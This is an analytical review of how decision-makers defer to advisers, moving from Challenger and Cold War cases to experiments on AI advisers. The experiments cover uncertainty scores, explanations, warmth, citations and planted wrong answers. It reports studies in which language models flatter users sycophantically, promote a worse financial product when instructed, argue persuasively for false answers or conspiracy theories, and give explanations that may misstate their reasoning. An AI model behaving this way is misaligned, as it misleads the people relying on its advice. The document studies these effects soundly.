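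The engineers argued their case imperfectly. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals best, could not quantify the danger and said only that the cold was "away from goodness". The seals had also leaked gas on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to be evidence against a link between leaks and temperature. In *Visual Explanations*, the statistician Edward Tufte (1997) blamed the engineers' charts, arguing that they never plotted the damage on every flight against temperature and that such a graph would have made the danger plain.

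The Rogers Commission's figures support him. Seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been less than a 1 in 200 chance that the seven launches with damage would include all four cold ones.

Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte's graph relied on temperatures the engineers did not have that evening. They added that it mixed air temperatures with seal temperatures and tracked the wrong kind of damage, since the engineers feared gas getting past the seals. Tufte is probably right that a fuller graph would have helped. But the engineers had clearly recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, and NASA's managers understood the recommendation well enough to argue against it.

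The managers' standard of proof did more harm than the charts. Boisjoly testified that they wanted the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, although the company normally had to show that a launch was safe. If losing the shuttle and its crew was even 100 times as bad as a delay, waiting was the better choice if launching that day added more than about one percentage point to the risk of losing them. Even without a conclusive graph, it was clear that this launch would be more than 20 degrees colder than any before it.

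### How far to question the experts

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Betts, 1977) compares the advice that soldiers and civilians gave American presidents in many decisions about using force after 1945. The soldiers were not generally keener than the civilians to start a war, but once one had begun they wanted to use more force, and sooner. They influenced presidents more when they advised against fighting than when they advised in favour.

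That could be a sensible way to treat advice. A general who recommends against using his own troops has less to gain from the advice, so it is easier to believe, like that of the consultant who wanted a late launch but named an early date. But a president may also follow such advice just because he fears the blame if he ignores a warning and it comes true. Betts's comparison shows whose advice prevailed but not whose was better.

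Samuel Huntington (1957), in *The Soldier and the State*, wanted civilians to set the aims of policy and leave military questions to professional officers, who would in return stay out of politics. Grundmann's version of preemption similarly limits deference to questions within the expert's field. Eliot Cohen (2002) argued against Huntington's division in *Supreme Command*, which describes how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion questioned their generals persistently, down to technical details, and sometimes replaced them. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue" because both sides speak bluntly but the civilian has the final say.

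The Bay of Pigs shows why Huntington's division is hard to maintain. Kennedy cancelled the air strikes for a political reason, but the decision had immediate military consequences. Esterline would have left such choices to the professionals. Cohen would answer that Kennedy should have questioned them more closely before changing their plan. On Wake Island, a few more questions might have exposed how little evidence MacArthur had. A leader can question an adviser without overruling him. Eisenhower questioned Stagg a great deal about his forecasts and never overruled them.

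Cohen's evidence is limited, however, because all four of his leaders won their wars. Hitler, who lost, also interfered in technical details and dismissed generals who disagreed with him. To test whether close questioning helps, a researcher would need to compare leaders who did it with leaders who didn't, and include losers in both groups.

### Hindsight and selection

In *High Noon*, Edgar Feuchtwanger recounts that after the Battle of Königgrätz an aide told Bismarck he was now a great man, but would have been "the greatest villain" if the crown prince's army had arrived too late. Bismarck's decision to fight would have been the same in either case.

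Experiments confirm that people judge decisions this way. Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about obscure events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew the ending thought it had been more likely, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) described medical decisions to participants, giving them the same information about the risks whatever the outcome. Participants rated a decision to operate as worse when the patient died.

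Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose engineers object before 20 launches, managers overrule them every time, and one rocket explodes. Historians will write about the explosion, and someone who reads only about that launch will think such objections are usually right, although only one in 20 was. The managers may still have been wrong to take a 5% risk every time. When managers accept an objection and cancel a launch, usually nobody finds out whether the rocket would have exploded. Eisenhower's postponement is unusual because everyone could see the storm come on the day he had avoided.

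A fairer judgement of a decision considers only what the principal knew or could have found out beforehand.

| Decision | Available beforehand | Learned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower, 1944 | Two-day forecasts had done well in May and five-day forecasts badly | A gale struck on the next possible date |
| Wilhelm I, 1866 | Cholera was spreading, and Austria might want revenge | Austria stayed out of the war of 1870 |
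| Truman, 1950 | China had threatened to intervene, and MacArthur's successes were in battle | Chinese troops crossed the border within days |
| Kennedy, 1961 | The Chiefs' "fair chance" applied to another landing site | No general uprising came |
| Kennedy, 1962 | An air strike might miss some missiles | Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons |
| Challenger, 1986 | No shuttle had flown below 53°F, and that flight's seals had leaked most | The joint failed |

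Even the middle column reflects some hindsight, because the outcome affects which facts seem worth listing. Truman's entry could just as accurately have been that the CIA and his commander in Korea both thought a Chinese attack unlikely, and that the warning came through a diplomat he distrusted. If China had stayed out of the war, historians would probably have remembered those facts instead.

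## How an AI adviser's wording changes trust and choice

When MacArthur answered "very little," Truman had to guess what number he meant. An AI system can give a number with every answer. Researchers can change that number, add an explanation or make the tone friendlier while keeping the recommendation the same, so any difference in how people act must come from the wording.

Few of these experiments ask for a first answer, however, so they usually record plain agreement, which overstates deference.

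### Stated uncertainty

Warren and colleagues showed 208 fact-checkers a certainty score beside each of the AI system's verdicts. The fact-checkers used 63% of the verdicts that scored above 50% and 47% of those that scored below. The score did not predict accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the eight claims so that the system was right half the time both above and below 50%.

The score was also easy to misread. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system answered "false", with 31% certainty. A reader could take this to mean a 31% chance that the claim is false, and conclude that it is probably true. But the claim is false, and the score measured how evenly the model's output was split between "true" and "false", not the probability of either.

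In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges instead of numbers, putting phrases like the one in the title before a system's answers to medical questions. The hedges made people accept fewer wrong answers. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) note in *The Decision to Verify* that people who had the system's help and could also search the web still scored lower than people who worked without the system.

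Hedges are useful only if a model hedges when it is more likely to be wrong, but its wording also depends partly on the conventions of the language it is writing in. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In Mandarin, 80% of its expressions of certainty were strong, compared with 42% in English, while in Japanese 59% were weak. A director who asks about her launch in Mandarin may therefore get a more confident-sounding answer than one who asks in Japanese, even if the model is equally accurate in both languages.

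### Explanations

Warren and colleagues also varied what came with the verdict. One group read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the score.

| Participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
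| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises some earlier experiments in which explanations had a clearer effect. The explanations made people rely more on an AI system without improving what the person and the system achieved together.

This can happen because a language model can often write a plausible case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In the first launch example, the system was right in 63% of its disagreements with the director. Suppose it gives a convincing explanation for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation should raise her estimate that the system is right from 63% to only 64%. If the system instead gave one for only half of its wrong recommendations, a convincing explanation should raise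 her estimate to 77%, and an unconvincing one should lower it to 15%. A director who has never compared the system's explanations with the outcomes can't know which case applies.

Accepting more of the system's advice, whether right or wrong, still helps the director if the system is more accurate than she is, and hurts her if it is less accurate.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that a readable and persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer and so give people unjustified confidence. If the system tells the director that it considered her competitors' plans, she can't easily tell whether those plans affected the recommendation.

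An explanation helps people tell correct advice from incorrect advice when checking the explanation is easier than answering the question themselves. The director confirmed the warning about the safety certificate with one phone call, but could not have confirmed that "market conditions favour patience" that way. Warren and colleagues' participants had the evidence next to the explanation, and one reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Yazan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which people checked claims either with ChatGPT's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT group was faster and about as accurate overall, but did worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

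Explanations can also discourage checking. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 83% of the participants without an explanation opened every piece of evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups with an explanation may have saved time without losing much, since all three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. But a person who relies on the explanation instead of checking the evidence can be misled if it isn't an honest summary.

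### Length

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, in text chats about British policy. Relative to a chat on a neutral subject, the AI systems moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved it by 8. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

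To try to close the gap, the researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They also made an AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater. The coaching made no clear difference, but the restricted AI's effect fell by about 4 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people felt they had learned less from it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, apparently whether or not the claims were true.

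The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. It also can't show whether length makes people follow wrong advice more readily than right advice, because policy opinions have no agreed right answer.

### Cited sources

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants could open the evidence with one click inside the task, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. People click much less when the sources are links to outside pages. In an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe, participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. Yet those who saw answers with sources accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had picked reliable sources, and the sources' names may have helped participants more than the contents did.

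A citation can also make a wrong answer seem more credible, even if nobody opens it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises research finding that people tend to trust answers with references, even irrelevant or fabricated ones, and lose some of that trust when they check them. Providing real references is not enough to prevent misplaced trust, because people may not open them. Yazan and colleagues gave participants a chatbot whose prepared answers, both right and wrong, contained working links. The linked pages made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

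Of the 199 participants, 82 checked ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who visited more websites were no more accurate, but those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. The second finding may only reflect the kind of person who consults a second AI tool, because participants chose whether and where to check.

Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names from their documents. Some participants then tried to judge how reliable a document was from its format, its language and above all its statistics, which can be invented like any other evidence.

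### Warmth

Yazan and colleagues mainly tested whether people still over-rely on a chatbot when they can easily check its answers on the web, but also whether a warm tone has an effect. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot gave the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. For the mirror question, the right answer was bottlenose dolphins and the wrong one was Asian elephants. About half the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others had one that gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and offered to explore the subject further.

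A chatbot's warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer. Someone who would have agreed with the neutral chatbot half the time would agree with the warm one about two thirds of the time. The estimated effect on right answers was almost the same size, which more naturally suggests that warmth makes people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues instead conclude that warmth leads to over-reliance, because the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant (p = 0.030) and the effect on right answers narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

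Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because those who rejected its answer could still choose one of two other wrong options. The chatbots also differed only modestly in how warm they seemed, with participants rating the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

The experiment measured participants' general trust in chatbots, but didn't test whether warmth increases trust. Participants with more trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The same was true of those who thought a question was easy for a chatbot, so their sense of what it could handle did little to help them judge its answers.

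### Sycophancy as persuasion

A sycophantic adviser agrees with people or flatters them, so it gives them no contrary advice to defer to. It can still persuade them by making them surer of what they already think. If the system praises a director's choice of a March date, she will be harder to persuade when her head of production asks for April.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 language models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

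Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants talk to one of two chatbots, over eight rounds, about a quarrel from their own lives. One chatbot took the participant's side about as often as commercial models do, and the researchers had altered the other so that it didn't. On seven-point scales, participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends than those who talked to the other. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

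Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object to Cheng and colleagues' comparison of models with humans because the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people expect an argument. One dataset also consisted entirely of posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The human approval rate in that dataset was therefore zero, so the models could only look more lenient. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that their human answers probably reflect American norms and don't define how a model should behave.

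The difference also appears in a fairer comparison. Maier and colleagues had people discuss a planned donation with either ChatGPT or another participant, then applied Cheng and colleagues' test for sycophancy to the conversations. ChatGPT affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's agreement was harmful, because giving £20 to charity instead of £40 isn't obviously wrong.

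The objection about Reddit doesn't apply to the experiment on quarrels either, because that experiment compared two chatbots. But it had no group without a chatbot, so the results can't show whether the agreeable chatbot made people more self-righteous or the other one made them doubt themselves. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and people who intend to apologise may not do it.

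### Persuasion with money at stake

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, participants gave 21p more on average after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7p more after chatting with one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

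The researchers could detect neither effect when they offered a new donation decision four and a half months later. The AI systems' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect.

A donation is neither right nor wrong. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built a choice with a right answer that most people could not see at a glance. Participants decided how much of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two providers that tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone investing x units each time, the final values are in proportion to

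(x − 2) × 0.91 with provider A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with provider B.

Provider A is therefore better up to 66 units and provider B from 67, whatever the market does. In some conditions, the adviser was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote one provider, chosen at random. In others, human advisers earned a commission for promoting one. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. The shares with advice were as follows.

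| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbots improved choices by over 23 percentage points or worsened them by over 29, depending on their instructions. By these figures, consulting them improves choices on average only if they promote the better provider more than about 55% of the time. When both promoted the worse provider, professionals worsened choices about as much as the chatbots did. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 people received their advice.

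Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Participants learned that the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. That should have made them wary of the recommendation and more interested in the fees, which they could have compared with a short calculation. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result by Salvi and colleagues (2026), who found that telling people about sponsorship did not significantly reduce how effectively a chatbot sold sponsored products.

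Doing well without advice gave participants little protection against a chatbot that promoted the worse provider. Among those who had invested at least 67 units, 88% chose the better provider without advice, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse one. However, some of the 88% may have been right by luck, because Provider B was better for everyone in this group and anyone who just looked for the lowest percentage fee would have picked it.

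Under the experiment's payment formula, a participant who invested all 100 units lost only about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse provider. With so little to lose, participants may have thought accepting the chatbot's word was a better use of time than doing the sum. People choosing a pension might check more carefully, though they would also face harder sums.

It isn't clear why the chatbot was more persuasive than the human advisers. Participants sent about as many messages to both, and although the chatbot wrote more, the length and style of its messages didn't account for its success. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without identifying the adviser. Conversations with the chatbot scored 6.2 out of 9 on average and those with humans 4.7, and this difference accounted for most of the chatbot's advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written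 the chatbot's messages, and it may rate arguments in its own style more highly.

### Advice that people trusted but did not act on

Maier and colleagues' experiment had 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others were entered in a lottery for £97 and chose how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody.

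People rated ChatGPT well above the human advisers on how rational and trustworthy it was and how convincing its advice was. The gap in trustworthiness was 0.92 standard deviations, which means ChatGPT's average rating was higher than about four fifths of the human advisers' ratings. ChatGPT also wrote eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

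Yet the differences in donations were not statistically significant. Donations averaged £25.80 after a chat with ChatGPT, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice.

One reason is that both kinds of adviser recommended much the same thing. When they named a sum, ChatGPT suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. Following either would therefore lead to about the same donation, even if people trusted one much more than the other. ChatGPT's suggestions apparently depended on whom it was talking to. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. If it had urged every participant to do the same, the experiment would have been a much better test of whether they would defer to it.

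Neither human advice nor ChatGPT's changed donations compared with no advice at all. The similarity of their suggestions doesn't explain this, but the way they advised may. Unlike the AI systems in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Greubel and colleagues, these advisers weren't told to push for anything. They seldom challenged a participant's plan; the human advisers did so outright in 3% of conversations and ChatGPT in none. What people had planned to give strongly predicted what they finally gave.

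The experiment also can't rule out a moderate effect. The ChatGPT group gave £4.60 less on average than the group without advice, with a margin of error of nearly £6 either way, so ChatGPT may have cut donations by as much as £10 or raised them by £1. The average could also hide opposite changes, if some people gave more after the conversation and others gave less. Participants would give money only if they won the lottery, so they may have thought less about the decision than people with £1 already in hand.

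The trust ratings may partly reflect agreement. Participants who felt that an adviser had supported their original plan also found that adviser less manipulative, whether it was ChatGPT or a person. An adviser can therefore get a high rating by recommending what the person already planned to do. If the director rates her system highly after a year in which it mostly endorsed her launch dates, her rating is a poor guide to what she will do when it advises her to wait.

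## Laboratory experiments with wrong AI advice

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers give people questions with known answers and an AI adviser set up to be wrong some of the time. They can then count how often people follow wrong advice, which trust ratings and donations cannot show.

### A chatbot that was right half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. They made a total of 9,593 attempts at problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

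In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven problems alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Participants who had the chatbot chose to open it for a little over half of the problems.

People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5% when it was set to give incorrect advice, including problems for which they never opened it. When they consulted it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time.

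The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 54% of the problems wrong, and Shaw and Nave didn't ask for a first answer, so they couldn't separate agreement from deference. But if participants who didn't open the chatbot did about as well as people who had none, its wrong answers led people who would have been right to answer wrongly in roughly a quarter of the consultations.

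### When access would pay

Suppose these rates held however accurate the chatbot was, and let q be the probability that it is right. A person with access would then get

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

per cent of the problems right. That is more than 45.8 once q is above 14.3 ÷ 39.5, or about 36%.

Access to the chatbot could help participants even if it was less accurate than they were, because they rejected 20% of the wrong answers they saw but only 7% of the right ones. Someone who followed it on every problem would need it to be right at least 45.8% of the time to do as well as they would alone.

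In the experiment, the chatbot was right about half the time. People with access to it got about 51% of answers right, compared with 46% for people who worked alone, but this was hardly better than the chatbot's own score. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time, the same behaviour would have produced 67% right answers, and always following it would have produced 90%. Participants would then have lost far more right answers by not opening the chatbot than by believing its mistakes.

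Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Across the three experiments, people followed the chatbot's advice in 73.2% of the consultations where it was wrong, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected the advice and answered correctly, which they counted as offloading. In the rest, people rejected the advice but still got the problem wrong.

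However, whether someone followed an answer doesn't show how much they thought about it. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and missed the trap also counts as having surrendered. The break-even figure is another reason to be careful with the term. "Surrender" sounds like a mistake, but a habit that would raise accuracy from 46% to 67% is not obviously one. Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational".

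The participants' confidence is better evidence that something went wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, but the gain in accuracy was only about half as large. Their confidence also didn't fall reliably when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

### Deadlines, payment and temperament

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every problem but one, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who used the chatbot at least twice did as follows on the other problems.

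| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% |

Chatbot users who got good advice under a deadline did better than people with no advice and unlimited time. But these users had chosen to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. Shaw and Nave expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot, but people with a deadline opened it slightly less often (50% of the time, compared with 54% without one), perhaps because typing a question takes time.

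In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% instead of 88%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. But they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

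Payment and feedback also raised people's accuracy on the problem without the chatbot, from 42% to 64%. The break-even point rose too, from about 31% to 53%, because people who do better alone need a more accurate adviser to benefit from its advice.

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, lost less accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the problems, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot.

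### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who receives advice can often admit that she doesn't know yet, rather than keep her own answer or take the adviser's. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit not knowing when an AI system has an answer ready.

In their five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. These details rarely appear in online text, so language models tend to make them up. The researchers used the model Step 3.5 Flash because it got these questions wrong almost every time. The model therefore produced the errors itself, but the researchers had picked questions that would lead to them.

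In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers to rule out technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer.

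| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, and people still declined to answer at about the same low rate as before. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

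The third experiment also measured confidence. Without payment, people who had no AI were 30% confident on average and got 28% right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People who could consult the AI were 76% confident and got 10% right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combines this rise in confidence with the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, which comes from a different experiment.

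The participants' mistake was to believe the AI. Given how confident they then were, answering made more sense than declining, because under the payment rule an answer is worth giving whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The mistake cost participants money. In the fourth experiment, paid participants without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 36 cents, a large loss relative to the basic fee of £0.30. Payment made people more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without payment, and more of their answers were right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the presence of AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

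From the participants' side, sensible delegation can explain the results, because they didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues argue otherwise, because the advice was nearly always wrong. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to a chatbot of that quality had fair grounds for trusting this one. With a good adviser, fewer "I don't know" answers would be an improvement, but Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the drop would be as large.

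The results show that people couldn't recognise the bad answers by reading them. Without payment, the share of right answers fell by about two thirds across the experiments, so the AI must have led some people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have given right ones.

These results look very different from those of experiments on human advice, in which people moved only about 39% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. But they usually had a first estimate of their own to defend, unlike the participants in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues.

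### Learning whom to trust

In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer.

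In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, which is called ground-truth feedback. The switch rates on the fifth question were as follows:

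| Fifth question | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was not reliably less convincing than one that had been right each time. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

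Among participants without feedback, those who began unsure rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right. Participants were also less likely to accept its false claims in the early conversations, which dealt with questions they felt confident about. But they didn't conclude that it was unreliable, and followed it just as often on the next question.

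Feedback mostly reduced people's trust in the adviser. In the first experiment, the share of participants who deferred to the adviser when it disagreed with them fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations if the adviser was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% if it was right half the time. The share rose from 80% to 95% if the adviser was always right. Trust was high from the beginning, so a good record could not raise it much.

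Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. With only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right if the person does the opposite of what it recommends, but few participants seem to have done this.

Among participants whose adviser had earned their trust, 67% (third row) gave up a right answer for a wrong one on the fifth question. That question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

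These participants were arguably right to defer, given what they knew. If someone starts with no idea how good an adviser is and sees it answer four out of four questions correctly, they can reasonably estimate a chance of about 83% that its next answer will be right. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. Across the experiments, they were wrong in 45% of the cases in which they felt at least 90% sure. At that accuracy, if their errors and the adviser's are independent, the adviser would be right in about 80% of disagreements. These participants had also just learned that two of their other confident answers were wrong.

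Feedback in the laboratory was immediate, always correct, and given for every piece of advice, which is much better than what most principals get. The advisers also differed as much as possible, with one always right and another always wrong. Suppose the director wants to know whether her system is right 80% of the time or only 60%. If the true figure is 80%, she will need about 25 outcomes on average before the evidence favours it by ten to one. At four launches a year, that takes more than six years.

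### Language models against human advisers

The fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with a person in 65%, but those figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the first conversations with a disagreement, participants switched to agree with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a person 50% of the time.

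A good record also increased switching more for the model than for human advisers. On the last question, participants switched 90% of the time if the model had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

People may have had good reason to credit the model more. The human advisers were other participants without special knowledge, and about half the time the researchers had told them to argue against their own first answer. Even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. When an adviser gives bad reasons for a right answer, learning that the answer was right is only weak evidence that the adviser will be right next time.

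The experiment therefore doesn't show that people prefer a language model to a competent human adviser. It also doesn't test how people react to the label "AI". The researchers called every adviser "an advisor", though most participants who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI.

### Whether true advice is more convincing

Jones and colleagues found that, in conversations where the truth of the advice was unrelated to the adviser's record, language models won people over in 81% of disagreements when they argued for the right answer and in 71% when they argued for the wrong one. This small difference suggests that a principal can't rely on discussion to expose an adviser's mistakes.

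This advantage grew with the person's initial confidence. True arguments succeeded only about one percentage point more often than false ones when people started out 50% confident, but about 17 points more often when they started out 90% confident. Higher confidence made people somewhat less likely to give up a right answer, and had less effect on whether they gave up a wrong one. At 90% confidence, people still gave up right answers about 60% of the time and wrong answers about 77% of the time.

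People tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when they are worst at telling good arguments from bad. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model was able to increase their belief in it.

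Human advisers had more trouble than the language model when arguing for wrong answers. On the last question of the fourth experiment, they succeeded 65% of the time with the right answer and 33% with the wrong one, compared with 78% and 63% for the language model. The human advisers may simply have been less skilled at defending a bad case, but a principal who is used to advice from people may expect a bad case to sound unconvincing.

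Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it. Participants who enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

### How far planted errors resemble real ones

Researchers have to add errors to the advice themselves because a good model may make too few to study. Their experiments can therefore measure how often people accept wrong advice, but not how often people receive it in ordinary use. Both rates affect the damage a model does. If its wrong answers mislead 80% of the people who see them, it does far more damage when it is wrong on one question in five than when it is wrong on one in 200.

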